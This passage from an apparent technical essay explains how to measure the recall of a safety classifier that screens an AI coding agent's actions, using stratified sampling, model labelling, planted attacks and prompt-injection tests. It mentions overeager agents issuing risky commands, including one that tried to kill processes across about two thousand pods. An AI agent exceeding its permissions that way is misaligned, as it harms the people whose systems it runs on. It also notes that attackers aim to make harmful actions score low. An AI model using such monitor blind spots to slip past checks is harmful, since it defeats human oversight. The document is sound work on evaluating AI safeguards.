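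Live traffic requires more labels because unsafe actions are rarer there. If 1,000 of a million actions were unsafe, a filter with the same error rates would flag 900 of them and leave about 899,000 actions unflagged. To show that recall is at least 80%, the team would have to rule out more than 225 misses, or 0.025% of the unflagged actions. That would mean labeling about 12,000 unflagged actions and finding none unsafe. If unsafe actions were ten times rarer, it would take about 120,000 labels.

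### Sampling by classifier score

Social media platforms face the same difficulty when they measure how much harmful content their moderation misses. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this should mean precision and recall rather than literal accuracy. Estimating recall from a plain random sample can require an extremely large number of labels, but they found in simulations that stratified sampling required far fewer. This method uses a classifier's scores to divide posts into groups, samples some groups more heavily than others, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

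Pinterest uses a continuous version of the idea. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily estimate of the share of views that go to content that violates a given policy. An item is more likely to be selected if it has more views or a higher risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. The estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by its selection probability.

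The risk score affects only which items Pinterest samples, and a separate labelling step decides whether they violate the policy. If the scores become less accurate, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it runs the measurement with both versions to confirm that the estimates agree within their uncertainty.

To see what scores can add in the running example, suppose 920 of the unflagged actions scored just below the filter's threshold and 8,000 scored well below it. Eight of the 10 missed unsafe actions are in the near-threshold group and two are in the low-scoring group. The team can label 892 actions. It labels half of the near-threshold group, giving each labeled action a weight of 2, and 432 of the low-scoring group, giving each a weight of about 18.5.

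With a plain random sample of 892, the estimated number of missed actions has a standard deviation of about 9.5 around the true value of 10. The stratified sample reduces this to about 6.6. A plain random sample would need about 1,650 labels to be as precise.

The advantage disappears if most of the unsafe actions score low. With two in the near-threshold group and eight in the low-scoring group, the standard deviation rises to 11.9, higher than if the team had ignored the scores. About 64% of the time, the 432 labels from the low-scoring group would also include no unsafe actions, and the team would estimate a recall of 98% and about two misses instead of the actual ten.

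The team would see the problem if it calculated how many unsafe actions it can't rule out. With no unsafe actions among 432, up to about 0.7% of the 8,000 low-scoring actions could be unsafe, or 56 actions. Labeling more actions near the threshold would not reduce that figure. This matters especially for guardrails, because an attacker tries to make a harmful action score low, and an overeager agent's commands often look routine. An unrelated classifier may help, since it could give high scores to some of the actions that the filter misjudged.

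### If labelling is too costly or too intrusive

Developers can object that labelling thousands of mostly harmless actions is a poor use of expert time. The strength of this objection depends on who does the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that a language model cut their labelling costs more than tenfold, with an F1 score within about 0.5% of human reviewers'. They tested the model against examples labelled by policy experts, and still send a random subsample to people every day.

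As with estimates of the base rate, a model's wrong labels can outnumber the real cases. If the model wrongly marked 0.5% of the 8,910 safe unflagged actions in the running example as unsafe, it would add about 45 false misses to the 10 real ones, and the filter's recall would appear to be 62%. People could correct this by checking only the 55 or so actions that the model marked. They still wouldn't see unsafe actions that both the filter and the model missed, so the model needs to make different mistakes from the filter.

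Privacy is a harder objection, because unflagged sessions contain private code and conversations, and nobody has a specific reason to suspect them. A developer can limit the sample to its own employees, or to customers who have agreed to the review, as Anthropic did for the flagged sessions. The sample can be random within that group, but the result applies to other customers only if their agents behave similarly.

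If random labelling isn't possible, developers can still learn something from planted cases, as in Anthropic's tester study, including whether an update causes new misses. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's attacks, it retested the classifier on unseen attacks. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. In live traffic, a team that reviewed only blocked actions would have seen the new catches but not the new misses.

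Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of unsafe action that their designers thought of, and repeating them adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the true success rate is below about 0.4%. However, the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and if a scenario nearly always ends the same way, the limit is closer to 4%. Even without auto mode or other permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded on average, so auto mode had very little to catch.

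A second detector can search the real traffic instead. If it finds 50 unsafe actions and the filter had flagged 45 of them, the filter's estimated recall is 90%. This method requires the two to make independent mistakes. If both tend to miss the same difficult cases, the estimate is too high. In the tester study, using the testers as the second detector would have put auto mode's recall at 96%, when it was actually 89%.

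Incident reports give a lower limit on the base rate and an upper limit on recall. In the running example, if users report four unsafe actions that the filter let through, its recall is at most 90 ÷ 94, or 96%. If they report none, the team has learned little. Dobi and colleagues explain that many harms go unreported, some users don't report content they were looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports to track. They found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the measured share of harmful views.

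Examples of successful blocks don't show what share of unsafe actions a filter misses. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including an attempt to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster). These examples show that auto mode can catch serious mistakes, but a filter with 90% recall and one with 10% recall could both produce three of them.
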